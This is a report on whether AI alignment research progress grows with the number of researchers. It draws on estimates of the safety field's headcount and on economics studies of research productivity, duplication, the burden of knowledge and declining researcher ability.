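# Does Alignment Progress Scale with the Number of Researchers? Evidence from the Productivity of Science

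## The question and the size of the alignment field

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Charitable foundations, AI companies and a few governments pay for it, and many of them want it to go faster. A funder with that aim, or the organiser of a programme that trains newcomers, has to decide whether to bring many more researchers into the field or to spend the same money on time, assistants and computing power for a few who seem likely to matter most.

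Alignment is a young field, so studies of sciences with longer records bear on this choice. Economists and information scientists have found that progress often grows less than proportionally with the number of researchers, and that a small share of researchers produces much of the output. Neither finding is enough by itself to show that alignment can stop worrying about headcount, although some people draw that conclusion and it may be correct.

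What counts as progress in alignment depends partly on what "aligned" means, and researchers disagree about that. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists six definitions in a note. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 definition is much more demanding, requiring that faults in the system's objectives cause no unintended behaviour on any physically possible input. Making today's chatbots behave better may count as progress under Christiano's definition but as very little under Carlsmith's.

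Some alignment researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose answers people can no longer check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can more easily tell which is being truthful. Other researchers put models into artificial scenarios to find out what they can do and tend to do (evaluations), or examine the insides of neural networks to learn how they reach decisions (interpretability). Still others work on monitors, traps and shutdown mechanisms to limit the damage if a system turns out to have bad goals. People in the field often call all of this "technical AI safety", and the available headcounts use that wider label.

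### How many people work on it

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, with a low bound of 99 and a high bound of 558, and another 100 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical areas. The curve he fitted to his data showed technical staff growing by about 28% a year. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people, or 1,100 in all.

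The technical number comes from a table of about 70 organisations, of which those still active have 604 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. More than half of the entries have five people or fewer. McAleese puts each organisation in a single category, so the split by subject is crude, and all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability. The split is still lopsided, with about 120 people in interpretability and eight in agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what an agent with goals is.

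McAleese based these numbers on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the big companies, he used research agendas and publications, and tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. This method misses several groups of people.

Company staff are probably the largest of them. The table has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader replied that DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. McAleese accepted that his figures could be too low, since many employees spend only part of their time on safety. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a much higher count. The companies would not give the columnist their staffing figures, so the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company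 websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times McAleese's figure.

Glass.ai counted broadly, though, including fellows on temporary contracts, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and people who try to keep chatbots from harming their users' mental health. Much of that work is useful, but few people would call it alignment research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give better ones. The true number for these companies is probably above 85 and may well be below 373, but nobody outside them can say with much confidence.

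The table also undercounts academics. It includes university groups that declare safety as their subject, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT, but not professors who only occasionally write an alignment paper. Independent researchers are nearly absent too. McAleese's 2022 total included around 80 people without a listed organisation, many of them independents or students whom he found through the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. The 2025 table lists only two individuals under their own names. There is also some overcounting, because the table includes 20 people from MATS, which trains new researchers, and not all of its staff do research.

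One reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, and by 2025 his estimate for the same year was above 100. The reader inferred that McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, and that the current count should therefore be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations but said he had also changed his method. His old model had each organisation grow steadily from its founding, while the new one assigns it today's size in every year since then, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. That would raise the early figures even if he had found nobody new. The change of method weakens the reader's argument but doesn't refute it. The argument implies that 900 to 1,200 people work on technical safety, and substituting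 Glass.ai's company figure in the 2025 table also gives about 900.

The change of method also affects growth rates. The new model puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year, compared with the earlier estimate of 28%. Overestimating the early years lowers the growth rate, and McAleese conceded that his 2015 figure was too high after a reader who remembered the period put the true number at 30 at most. Growth from 300 people in 2022 to 604 in 2025 works out to about 26% a year. Most of that rise looks real, because organisations founded in 2023 or later hold about 240 of the 604 people. The rise in non-technical staff from 100 to 500 is more doubtful. About 290 of the 500 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, so a good part of the increase must come from more thorough counting.

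A full count for 2026 by the same method does not seem to exist. Growth at 21% would put the technical field at around 730 people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives an estimate of "only a few thousand people", but that covers everyone who works on the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. A reasonable range for technical work is 600 to 1,200 people.

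Whether that is a small number depends on the comparison. McAleese, using ChatGPT and web search, estimated about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and about 3,000 each for the Human Genome Project and the particle-physics laboratory CERN. He took these figures as a sign that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another commenter answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. The comparisons are suggestive at best. Most are projects that succeeded and had a goal everyone could recognise, and none shows how much slower the work would have gone with a quarter of the staff, which is what the decision about hiring depends on.

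### Total, average and marginal output

Economists have standard terms for how output changes with headcount. Total output is everything the field produces in a year. Average output is the total divided by headcount. Marginal output is what one more researcher adds to the total. Elasticity is the percentage by which total output rises when headcount rises by one per cent. An elasticity of 1 means that output grows in proportion to headcount, and an elasticity below 1 means that returns to headcount diminish.

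Take an invented field in which 100 researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, whatever a unit may be, and suppose that each doubling of headcount multiplies output by 1.6. With N for headcount and Y for total output, that is

Y = 100 × (N / 100)^0.68

The exponent is the elasticity. Under the doubling rule, it is log 1.6 divided by log 2, or about 0.68. Marginal output is the slope of this curve, which for a power law always equals the elasticity times average output.

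| Researchers | Total output | Average output | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 256 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

As the field grows from 100 to 400 researchers, average output per researcher falls by more than a third. The 401st researcher still adds 0.43 units a year, about two-thirds of the average, so the decline doesn't mean that the field is full. If a unit is worth far more than a researcher's salary and computing costs, the funder should keep hiring, and should probably have hired faster.

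The example works because 0.68 is a fairly high elasticity. At 0.2, doubling the field would raise output by only 15%, and a newcomer would add a fifth of the average. Elasticity could even be negative, if newcomers took up so much of the senior researchers' time that total output fell. Average output falls in all of these cases, so a falling average shows only that the marginal researcher adds less than the average one, not how much less.

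The estimated output of an additional researcher also depends on the size of the field, which is uncertain between 600 and 1,200 people. For a given total output and elasticity, an additional researcher adds half as much in a field of 1,200 as in a field of 600.

### Diminishing returns and concentration

A field has diminishing returns when each added researcher adds less to total output than the last, and its output is concentrated when a few researchers produce most of it. Either can happen without the other. People often cite both in the same argument, usually to conclude that a few people matter and the rest do not.

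Suppose that output in the invented field is heavily concentrated, with 10 of its 100 researchers producing 80 of its 100 units and the other 90 producing the remaining 20. If the field doubles by recruiting people with the same mix of ability, 20 top researchers will produce 160 units and 180 others will produce 40. Output doubles to 200 units, so elasticity is exactly 1. McAleese got the same kind of result in 2022 when he applied Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly authors publish, to posts on the Alignment Forum.

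Conversely, a field can have diminishing returns even if nobody in it stands out. Suppose a hundred equally able people work on the same narrow problem and each produces one unit. If a hundred more equally able people join them, they will partly repeat each other's work, and everyone's output will drop to 0.8 units.

Concentrated output supports backing a few people only under an extra assumption about who joins next. If everyone with star potential has already joined the field with 10 stars, the next hundred recruits will resemble the 90 others and add about 22 units between them. Total output then rises from 100 to 122 as headcount doubles, an elasticity of about 0.29. The original field is as concentrated as before and headcount grows by the same amount, but hiring now looks like a poor use of money.

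The effect of adding researchers therefore depends a good deal on how productive the next recruit will be, and on whether anyone can tell in advance. If selectors can pick out the productive 10 from the other 90 before they have done any work, funders do better to be selective. Otherwise, the field has to take on many people to find them. Even with good selection, extra money for a proven researcher may bring little if that person is already short of time, and someone else might have made the same discoveries a year later. A researcher's large share of past output doesn't rule out either possibility.

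To find out which of these invented fields alignment resembles, this report first explains how to measure progress and why output per researcher falls. It then covers the share of the work that the top few researchers produce, and what happened in other fields when leading researchers died or headcount grew very large. Finally, it uses this evidence to judge which kinds of alignment work many people can do at once, and to calculate what one more researcher adds.

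## Choosing a measure of progress: what "ideas are getting harder to find" shows

Estimating what an additional researcher adds to a field requires first deciding what counts as output. In real sciences, output has to be something measurable, and two sensible measures can give opposite results from the same data.

The claim that research yields less and less usually goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find in every case. Their 2017 working paper, an earlier version, has the detailed figures.

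### How they define research productivity

Many economic theories assume that a technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people researching it. If A is the level of the technology, Ȧ the amount added to it in a year and S the number of researchers, then

Ȧ / A = α × S

Bloom and colleagues call α research productivity. It is the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, its research productivity is 0.005% per researcher.

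Most of these theories treat α as constant. A thousand researchers could then, for example, keep improving a technology by 5% a year forever, and two thousand could improve it by 10% a year. This is a demanding assumption because 5% of an advanced technology is a much bigger step than 5% of a primitive one, so the same thousand people would have to take bigger steps every year. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers manage this anywhere.

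"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures S as research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which stands in for the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the effective number of researchers, which is how many skilled people the money could have hired rather than a headcount. If the wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million has 100 effective researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment. Without this division, rising salaries alone would make research seem less productive. The division also gives less weight to weaker recruits, but only to the extent that they earn less.

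### What they found

| Area | Period | Output | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | % growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seeds | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat seeds | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | number approved | 9-fold | 5-fold |
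| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | years of life saved | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | % growth in productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's Law), a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same. The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending is counted. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later research probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Counting each firm's research in proportion to the semiconductor share of its patents gives an eightfold fall, while one of the broader counts gives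 a 26-fold fall.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year on average while research on better seeds multiplied, so research productivity fell. The falls are smaller if research on pesticides and other crop protection also counts as effort, and on that measure research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by drug approvals and years of life saved instead of growth rates. Approvals by the US regulator show little trend. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated how many years of life falling death rates had saved. Spending on each disease is hard to find, so they measured research effort by the number of medical papers about it. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one.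 But cancer research had been getting more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so a field can apparently become easier for a while before it becomes harder.

For the whole economy, the output of research is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. This growth has fallen by a little under half since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Research productivity halves about every 13 years on this measure, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

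### The same results on a different yardstick

Research productivity can fall like this because of how it is defined, even if each researcher gets as much done as before. Suppose that 10 researchers add 10 results a year to a stock of 100, and that some years later 100 researchers add 100 results a year to a stock of 1,000.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 100 |
| Existing stock of results | 100 | 1,000 |
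| New results a year | 10 | 100 |
| Results per researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Growth rate of the stock | 10% | 10% |
| Research productivity (growth rate / researchers) | 1% | 0.1% |

Every researcher produces one result a year in both periods, yet research productivity falls tenfold because the stock is ten times as large in the later period. This can happen even if the later researchers are just as fast and able and their problems are no harder. To keep research productivity constant, each of them would have to produce ten results a year.

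Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as a proportional improvement, so the 100 later results contain no more ideas than the 10 early ones. That makes sense for chips if a clever trick raises the number of transistors by some percentage, since the same trick then adds far more transistors to an advanced chip than to a primitive one. It makes less sense if a new result is worth the same whether the field already has 100 results or 1,000. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

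In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) accepted that progress is getting harder when the level of research effort is compared with percentage growth in the technology, but saw no reason to make that comparison the benchmark. He didn't propose another benchmark and said he had to think about it more.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) took the objection much further in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Both assumptions fit the historical curve equally well.

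Guzey and colleagues also complained that the unit changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line, but they used percentages for crop yields and total factor productivity, which have also risen in roughly straight lines since the middle of the twentieth century. Guzey and colleagues argued that choosing the unit to match the historical pace of progress determines the result in advance, because output then looks flat and research productivity must fall whenever effort rises. This is a fair warning, but it is too strong for the medical results, since cancer research became more productive for a decade when measured in years of life.

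Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021, in a note that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay. They wrote that ideas have no natural unit, so they had focused on the exponential growth that underlies a century of rising living standards. Straight-line growth strengthens their case, because if a straight line already takes exponentially more research, an exponential curve must take even more. They also asked whether anyone believed that the same number of equally good researchers was working on chips in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues had shown that a few assumptions about talent and bureaucracy could cancel the 18-fold rise, but they too called a constant number of researchers "extremely unlikely".

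The reply is convincing on the question that Bloom and colleagues set out to answer. A constant number of researchers does not seem to sustain constant percentage growth, and theories that assume it does are probably wrong. Whether researchers also get less done in absolute terms depends on how much the technology has improved. Ȧ / S, the absolute improvement per researcher, equals research productivity multiplied by A. For chips, A has grown about a millionfold, so absolute improvement per researcher has risen despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Crop yields have only roughly doubled since 1960, so the 52-fold fall for corn becomes a fall of about 25-fold in absolute terms. The correction is also small for total factor productivity, which by the critics' own figures rose by only a third between 1970 and 2019. The medical results don't use percentages, so they need no correction.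 Outside chips, then, absolute improvement per researcher has generally still fallen.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

The critics also complained that total factor productivity may be a poor measure of ideas, whether progress is counted in percentages or absolute amounts. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count of a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Crop yields have a similar weakness. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of researchers who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because a new seed is a risk. Yields would stagnate, and under Bloom and colleagues' method this would look like a failure of research.

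Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate how well research produces ideas from how well ideas produce growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that research spending had risen threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then used patents to measure ideas.

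Among firms that report research spending, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level by 2012–2016. Earlier studies had found a decline, as did Fort and colleagues when they looked only at publicly traded firms. The difference seems to come from a change in which firms invent. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 30% in the 2010s, and publicly traded firms' share also fell, so studies limited to either group miss a growing share of patents.

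They also followed individual firms over time to see how each firm's patents changed with its research spending. The elasticity was 0.26 in the first five years and 0.48 in the last five, so doubling research spending went with about 20% more patents at the start and about 40% more at the end. This association may not be causal, and even an elasticity of 0.48 means strongly diminishing returns within a firm. The elasticity also doesn't measure what happens when a whole field doubles its research spending, because firms can copy, help or obstruct one another.

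One result of the comparison fits Bloom and colleagues' argument better. After allowing for changes in each firm's research, Fort and colleagues tested for a decline in patenting common to all firms. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one was the most obvious version, which compares patents granted with research spending.

The link from patents to growth has not weakened. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and the relationship was strongest in the later years. The part of growth that patents do not account for did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues attribute this decline to factors common to the whole economy, and mention that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. If so, their title is a little too optimistic, because each idea now does less for firms other than its owner.

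How well this defends research depends on whether patents are a good measure of ideas. In their favor, an invention has to be new to earn a patent, a firm has to think it worth protecting, and the records cover decades and nearly every industry. But firms keep some inventions secret and file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. A patent on a trivial change also counts as much as one on an important change, and the patent office's standards can loosen or tighten over the years.

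To try to address several of these problems, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged in the years of the personal computer and the internet, dropped sharply, and ended above where they started. These measures miss ideas that nobody patents, and Fort and colleagues concede that such ideas may have become scarcer. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper, avoids this problem by relating research directly to productivity in US manufacturing. It reports that returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, while the results of research went out of date faster, so the evidence on this side does not come only from patents.

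The papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Patents per research dollar is a plain count, like results per researcher in the worked example, and it can rise while Bloom and colleagues' measure falls. Dividing it by the existing stock of patents converts it to their measure. If that stock grew by more than half over the four decades, as it almost certainly did, a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar is a fall in research productivity in their sense. On this reading, researchers find as much per dollar as they used to, but their discoveries no longer amount to the same percentage growth.

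### What to count in alignment

Papers are the easiest output to count in alignment, but they are the weakest measure of progress. Bloom and colleagues treated papers on cancer as effort and years of life as the result, and it seems right to treat alignment papers as effort too. Counting them would show how active the field is and where people are working. But output could hold steady at one paper per researcher for ten years without AI systems becoming any easier to supervise. The count would also miss much of the unpublished work of company researchers, just as patent counts miss trade secrets. And if funders rewarded papers, researchers would presumably write more of them.

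Solved subproblems are a closer measure of progress. One might be a version of debate that works reliably on questions the judges can't check, and another might be an interpretability method that finds a hidden goal testers have deliberately trained into a model. A count of these would resemble the count of new drugs, and would show whether the field is solving its problems and whether adding researchers speeds it up. But a regulator decides when a drug qualifies, and nobody has that role in alignment. Someone who accepts Christiano's definition of an aligned system may call a problem solved when someone who accepts Carlsmith's thinks the work has hardly begun. Subproblems also differ in importance, as drugs do. Only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes.

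Most funders want alignment research to reduce risk, and the amount of risk removed corresponds to the years of life saved in medicine. Doctors can count deaths every year, but nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Estimates of that probability depend on who makes them, and they would also change for reasons unrelated to alignment research, such as the release of a more capable system or a new law. A safety method also removes no risk if no company uses it, just as better seeds don't raise yields if farmers don't plant them. A funder who looked only at total risk could conclude that researchers had failed when companies had not adopted their methods.

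For decisions about headcount, the most workable measure is probably a count of solved subproblems, each weighted by a rough judgement of how much risk the solution would remove if companies used it. Actual use is worth tracking separately, much as Fort and colleagues separated ideas from growth. The weights will be guesses, and people will argue about them, but a plain count amounts to giving every solution the same weight.

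This measure does not include a growth rate, and it doesn't need one if alignment is a finite problem. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 equally difficult results and each researcher produces one a year. Ten researchers would need 100 years, and 100 researchers would need 10. Because Ȧ equals S, research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense is 1 / A. It falls from 1% when the field has 100 results to 0.1% when it has all 1,000, regardless of the number of researchers. This decline occurs even though each researcher works at the same speed throughout and more researchers would finish sooner.

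A finite problem can still have diminishing returns. The last 100 results may take as much work as the first 900, in which case results per researcher would fall too, and each new hire would add less. Risk may also fall unevenly. If safety requires solving ten subproblems, and any one left unsolved can cause the disaster, solving nine may remove very little risk, and the researcher who solves the tenth will seem to have removed nearly all of it.

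Alignment may not be a finite problem, however. If methods that work on one generation of AI systems fail on the next, the field has to keep improving them for as long as the systems improve, and possibly at the same rate. Its position would then be much closer to that of the chip engineers, and percentage growth would be a reasonable measure of progress. Research effort on chips had to grow 18-fold over four decades to keep them improving at a constant rate, so the alignment field could fall behind even while adding researchers.

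## Separating harder problems, duplicated work and weaker recruits

Output per researcher can fall because the remaining problems are harder, because researchers repeat or obstruct one another's work, or because a growing field has to recruit less able people. A funder who sees only the fall can't tell which cause is responsible, and the remedies differ. Coordination can reduce duplication and careful selection can keep out weak recruits, but neither makes the remaining problems easier.

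### The idea production function

Economists separate these causes with an idea production function, an equation for the flow of new ideas. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced the usual version in 1995:

Ȧ = c × A^φ × Z^λ

As before, Ȧ is the yearly addition to the stock A, here a stock of ideas, and c is a constant. Z is research labour, which is headcount multiplied by average ability, so a researcher who gets twice as much done as another counts double. Weaker recruits reduce Z per head, duplicated work corresponds to a λ below 1, and problems that get harder as the field advances correspond to a low φ.

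The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, is the elasticity of the flow of ideas with respect to research labour at a given moment. If a field quadruples its labour by adding equally able people, it produces four times as many ideas a year at λ = 1, about 2.8 times as many (4^0.75) at λ = 0.75, and only twice as many at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, each researcher therefore produces half as much as before, although nobody has become less able and the problems are the same. This could happen because two laboratories raced to the same result, or because ten groups wanted the same computing cluster. λ can also exceed 1 if colleagues make each other more productive, as might happen when people join a field so small that its members have nobody to check their work.

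The exponent φ, the spillover parameter, measures how the existing stock affects the search for new ideas. If the stock doubles and research labour stays the same, the results are:

| φ | New ideas a year | Growth rate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| −1 | halves | falls to a quarter |

If φ is 1, research productivity is constant, which is the assumption Bloom and colleagues tested. If φ is between 0 and 1, researchers add more each year in absolute terms, but percentage growth declines. If φ is below 0, earlier researchers have used up the easy ideas, so each new idea takes more work.

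A long record of growth is not enough to separate φ from λ. When labour and ideas both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that

growth rate of A = λ / (1 − φ) × growth rate of Z

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats the fraction λ / (1 − φ) as the main quantity to estimate. The fraction equals one-third if λ = 1 and φ = −2, but also if λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.25. Both pairs fit the same steady history, although the first describes a field with no duplication and problems that quickly get harder, and the second a field with severe duplication.

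The two pairs have very different consequences for hiring. Suppose a field would add 10% to its stock of ideas over some period with constant staff, but instead quadruples its research labour at the start. The stock then grows by about 32% with the first pair of values and by about 14% with the second. The growing difficulty of problems is therefore a poor argument against hiring, since extra people still speed up progress a good deal, and duplication is a much better argument.

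### Published estimates and their uncertainty

Charles Jones's original evidence was that the number of researchers in rich countries had grown for decades without any acceleration in productivity growth, which is hard to reconcile with a φ of 1. Later economists have tried to estimate φ, and *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) collects several of their values. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply about −2.1, and Fernald and Jones used −1.63. Jones considered −2.03, −4 and −19 in a 2002 paper. Peters got 0.88 by combining a model of regional growth with data on Germany's post-war population expulsions. These differences matter a great deal in growth theory, where population growth of 1% a year implies long-run income growth of 0.33% a year if φ is −2 and 2% if φ is 0.5.

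The values of φ differ just as widely between industries. If λ is 1, the factor by which research productivity falls equals the growth factor of A raised to the power 1 − φ. For chips, research productivity fell 18-fold while the transistor count rose more than a millionfold, which gives a φ of about 0.8. For corn seeds, research productivity fell 52-fold while yields less than doubled, which gives a φ of roughly −6. Earlier ideas therefore seem to have helped later chip researchers a lot, even though research productivity fell for chips too.

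Estimates of λ mostly come from regressions of patents on research effort. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects results from the 1980s to the 2000s. The elasticity of new ideas to research effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.85 and is usually below 0.5, while the elasticity to existing ideas ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

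The regressions thus tend to point to duplication and the growth comparisons to harder problems, partly because the growth comparisons usually set λ to 1, which leaves φ to account for everything. The regressions can also mislead, because changes in patent law can change the number of patents for reasons unrelated to research. Erdil and colleagues warn that such noise in the measure of effort would make λ look lower than it is.

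More broadly, they warn against trusting any of these numbers very far. The equation has three unknowns, so estimating them takes at least four dated measurements of the stock of ideas even with perfect data, and more with noisy data. Researchers also often don't know which inputs to count. For progress in computer chess, they could count only the people who work on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base.

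Measures of output are also unreliable. Chinese total factor productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 according to one set of official figures, but its growth was near zero according to another widely used dataset. Erdil and colleagues found that including research effort in a model often does not improve its fit to the data, so a λ of 0, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect, fits about as well as any other value.

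All of these problems are worse in alignment, because both its headcount and its output are so uncertain. Much of its progress may also depend on computing power and on advances elsewhere in machine learning, which a headcount leaves out. An estimate of λ or φ made directly from alignment data would mean very little at present, so estimates from other fields are useful mainly for showing what range is plausible.

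### The burden of knowledge

Problems can get harder even if good ideas never run low, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author) set out this mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need teams to solve problems that one person could once have handled.

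Jones looked for both responses in records of American inventors. Over time, inventors got their first patent at an older age, moved between fields less and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge, but age at first patent hardly varied between fields, which surprised him. If a burden of knowledge exists, it lowers φ, because each new idea takes more effort as the stock of ideas grows. Part of that effort is teaching, so a good textbook or course can reduce it.

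The burden of knowledge is probably still light in alignment, whose literature goes back only a couple of decades. Newcomers have to learn machine learning first, but much of what they learn soon goes out of date, so the amount they need to know may not grow as steadily as it does in a field like physics.

### How Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall in ability

Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the quality of researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. Lorenz Ekerdt of the US Census Bureau and Kai-Jie Wu of Penn State think this leaves out most of the problem. If researchers become less able, their average wage falls, and dividing by a lower wage hides the decline. An ideal correction would divide by the price of a fixed amount of ability, but nobody observes that price.

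Ekerdt and Wu count researchers as 0.6% of the US labour force in 1960 and 1.4% in 2017, and the number of researchers rose more than sixfold. They argue that a profession can't expand that much without changing who joins it. Marginal researchers are those who would leave, or would never have joined, if conditions were slightly worse. Expansion lowers average ability if they are less able than the average researcher and raises it if they are more able.

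In Ekerdt and Wu's model, each person has a general ability that pays off only with a college degree, an ability for research and an ability for other graduate work. People go to college if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and graduates then choose between research and other jobs based on pay and preference. Because earnings in the model depend on ability, Ekerdt and Wu could infer people's abilities from their pay.

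One source of evidence was the spread of earnings, which should widen in a sector that recruits from further down the ability range. It did widen among researchers and other graduates after 1960. The other source was people who changed jobs. The National Survey of College Graduates interviewed some of the same people in 2013 and 2015, and nearly a quarter of the researchers had left research by the second interview. Researchers who stayed earned about 6% more than people who moved into or out of research. Among graduates in other jobs, movers earned about 17% more than those who stayed. If movers are close to the margin, marginal researchers are less able than average.

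The share of graduates who became researchers fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%, and this stronger selection slightly raised the estimate of average researcher ability. But the share of the labour force with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and in the model the new graduates were much less able on average than the old. Overall, estimated average researcher ability fell 49% between 1960 and 2017. In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extended the data to 2021 and put the fall at 52.6%.

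A sixfold rise in headcount with a halving of average ability is only a threefold rise in research labour. According to the abstract of the current version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, research productivity fell half as much after this adjustment as earlier work had documented. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu (2025) showed that the adjustment raised φ from −0.72 to 0.07, so that existing ideas go from hindering researchers to very slightly helping them. With population growth of 1% a year, predicted long-run growth in total factor productivity rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year. The latest abstract gives the more cautious conclusion that allowing for selection "can lead to substantial upward revisions" in predicted growth.

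The calculation in the slides sets λ to 1, so the adjusted φ still includes the effect of duplication. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a φ of about 0.54. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the composition effect depends on researchers' share of the labour force and stops when that share stops rising, whereas duplication depends on the number of researchers and continues as long as that number grows.

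### How far to trust the estimate

Statistical error is a small concern, since resampling the data moves the 52.6% by only a few points. Adjusting earnings for sex and race hardly changes it either. A larger worry is that most of the estimated decline comes from the wider spread of earnings. Earnings would also spread out if employers had come to pay more for the same difference in skill, even with no change in who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu showed that the spread widened among researchers under 35 and within individual occupations, which rules out an ageing workforce and a changing mix of jobs as the cause, but not higher pay for skill. Their estimate also covers only the effect of who becomes a researcher. If better schooling had made the whole population more capable, average ability among researchers would have fallen by less than half.

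Two other pieces of evidence support the direction of the result, though not necessarily its size. Scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test fell among American scientists and engineers, but not among other workers, between the generation surveyed from 1979 and the one surveyed from 1997. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study of Denmark by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

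Ekerdt and Wu checked this more directly using US patents. They grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted the citations that patents from the first ten years of each career received in the ten years after they were granted. After adjusting for grant year, the 1990s cohort got about 13% fewer citations than the 1980s cohort, the 2000s cohort 30% fewer and the 2010s cohort 43% fewer. Controlling for technology and team size made little difference. Later cohorts also produced fewer "breakthrough" patents.

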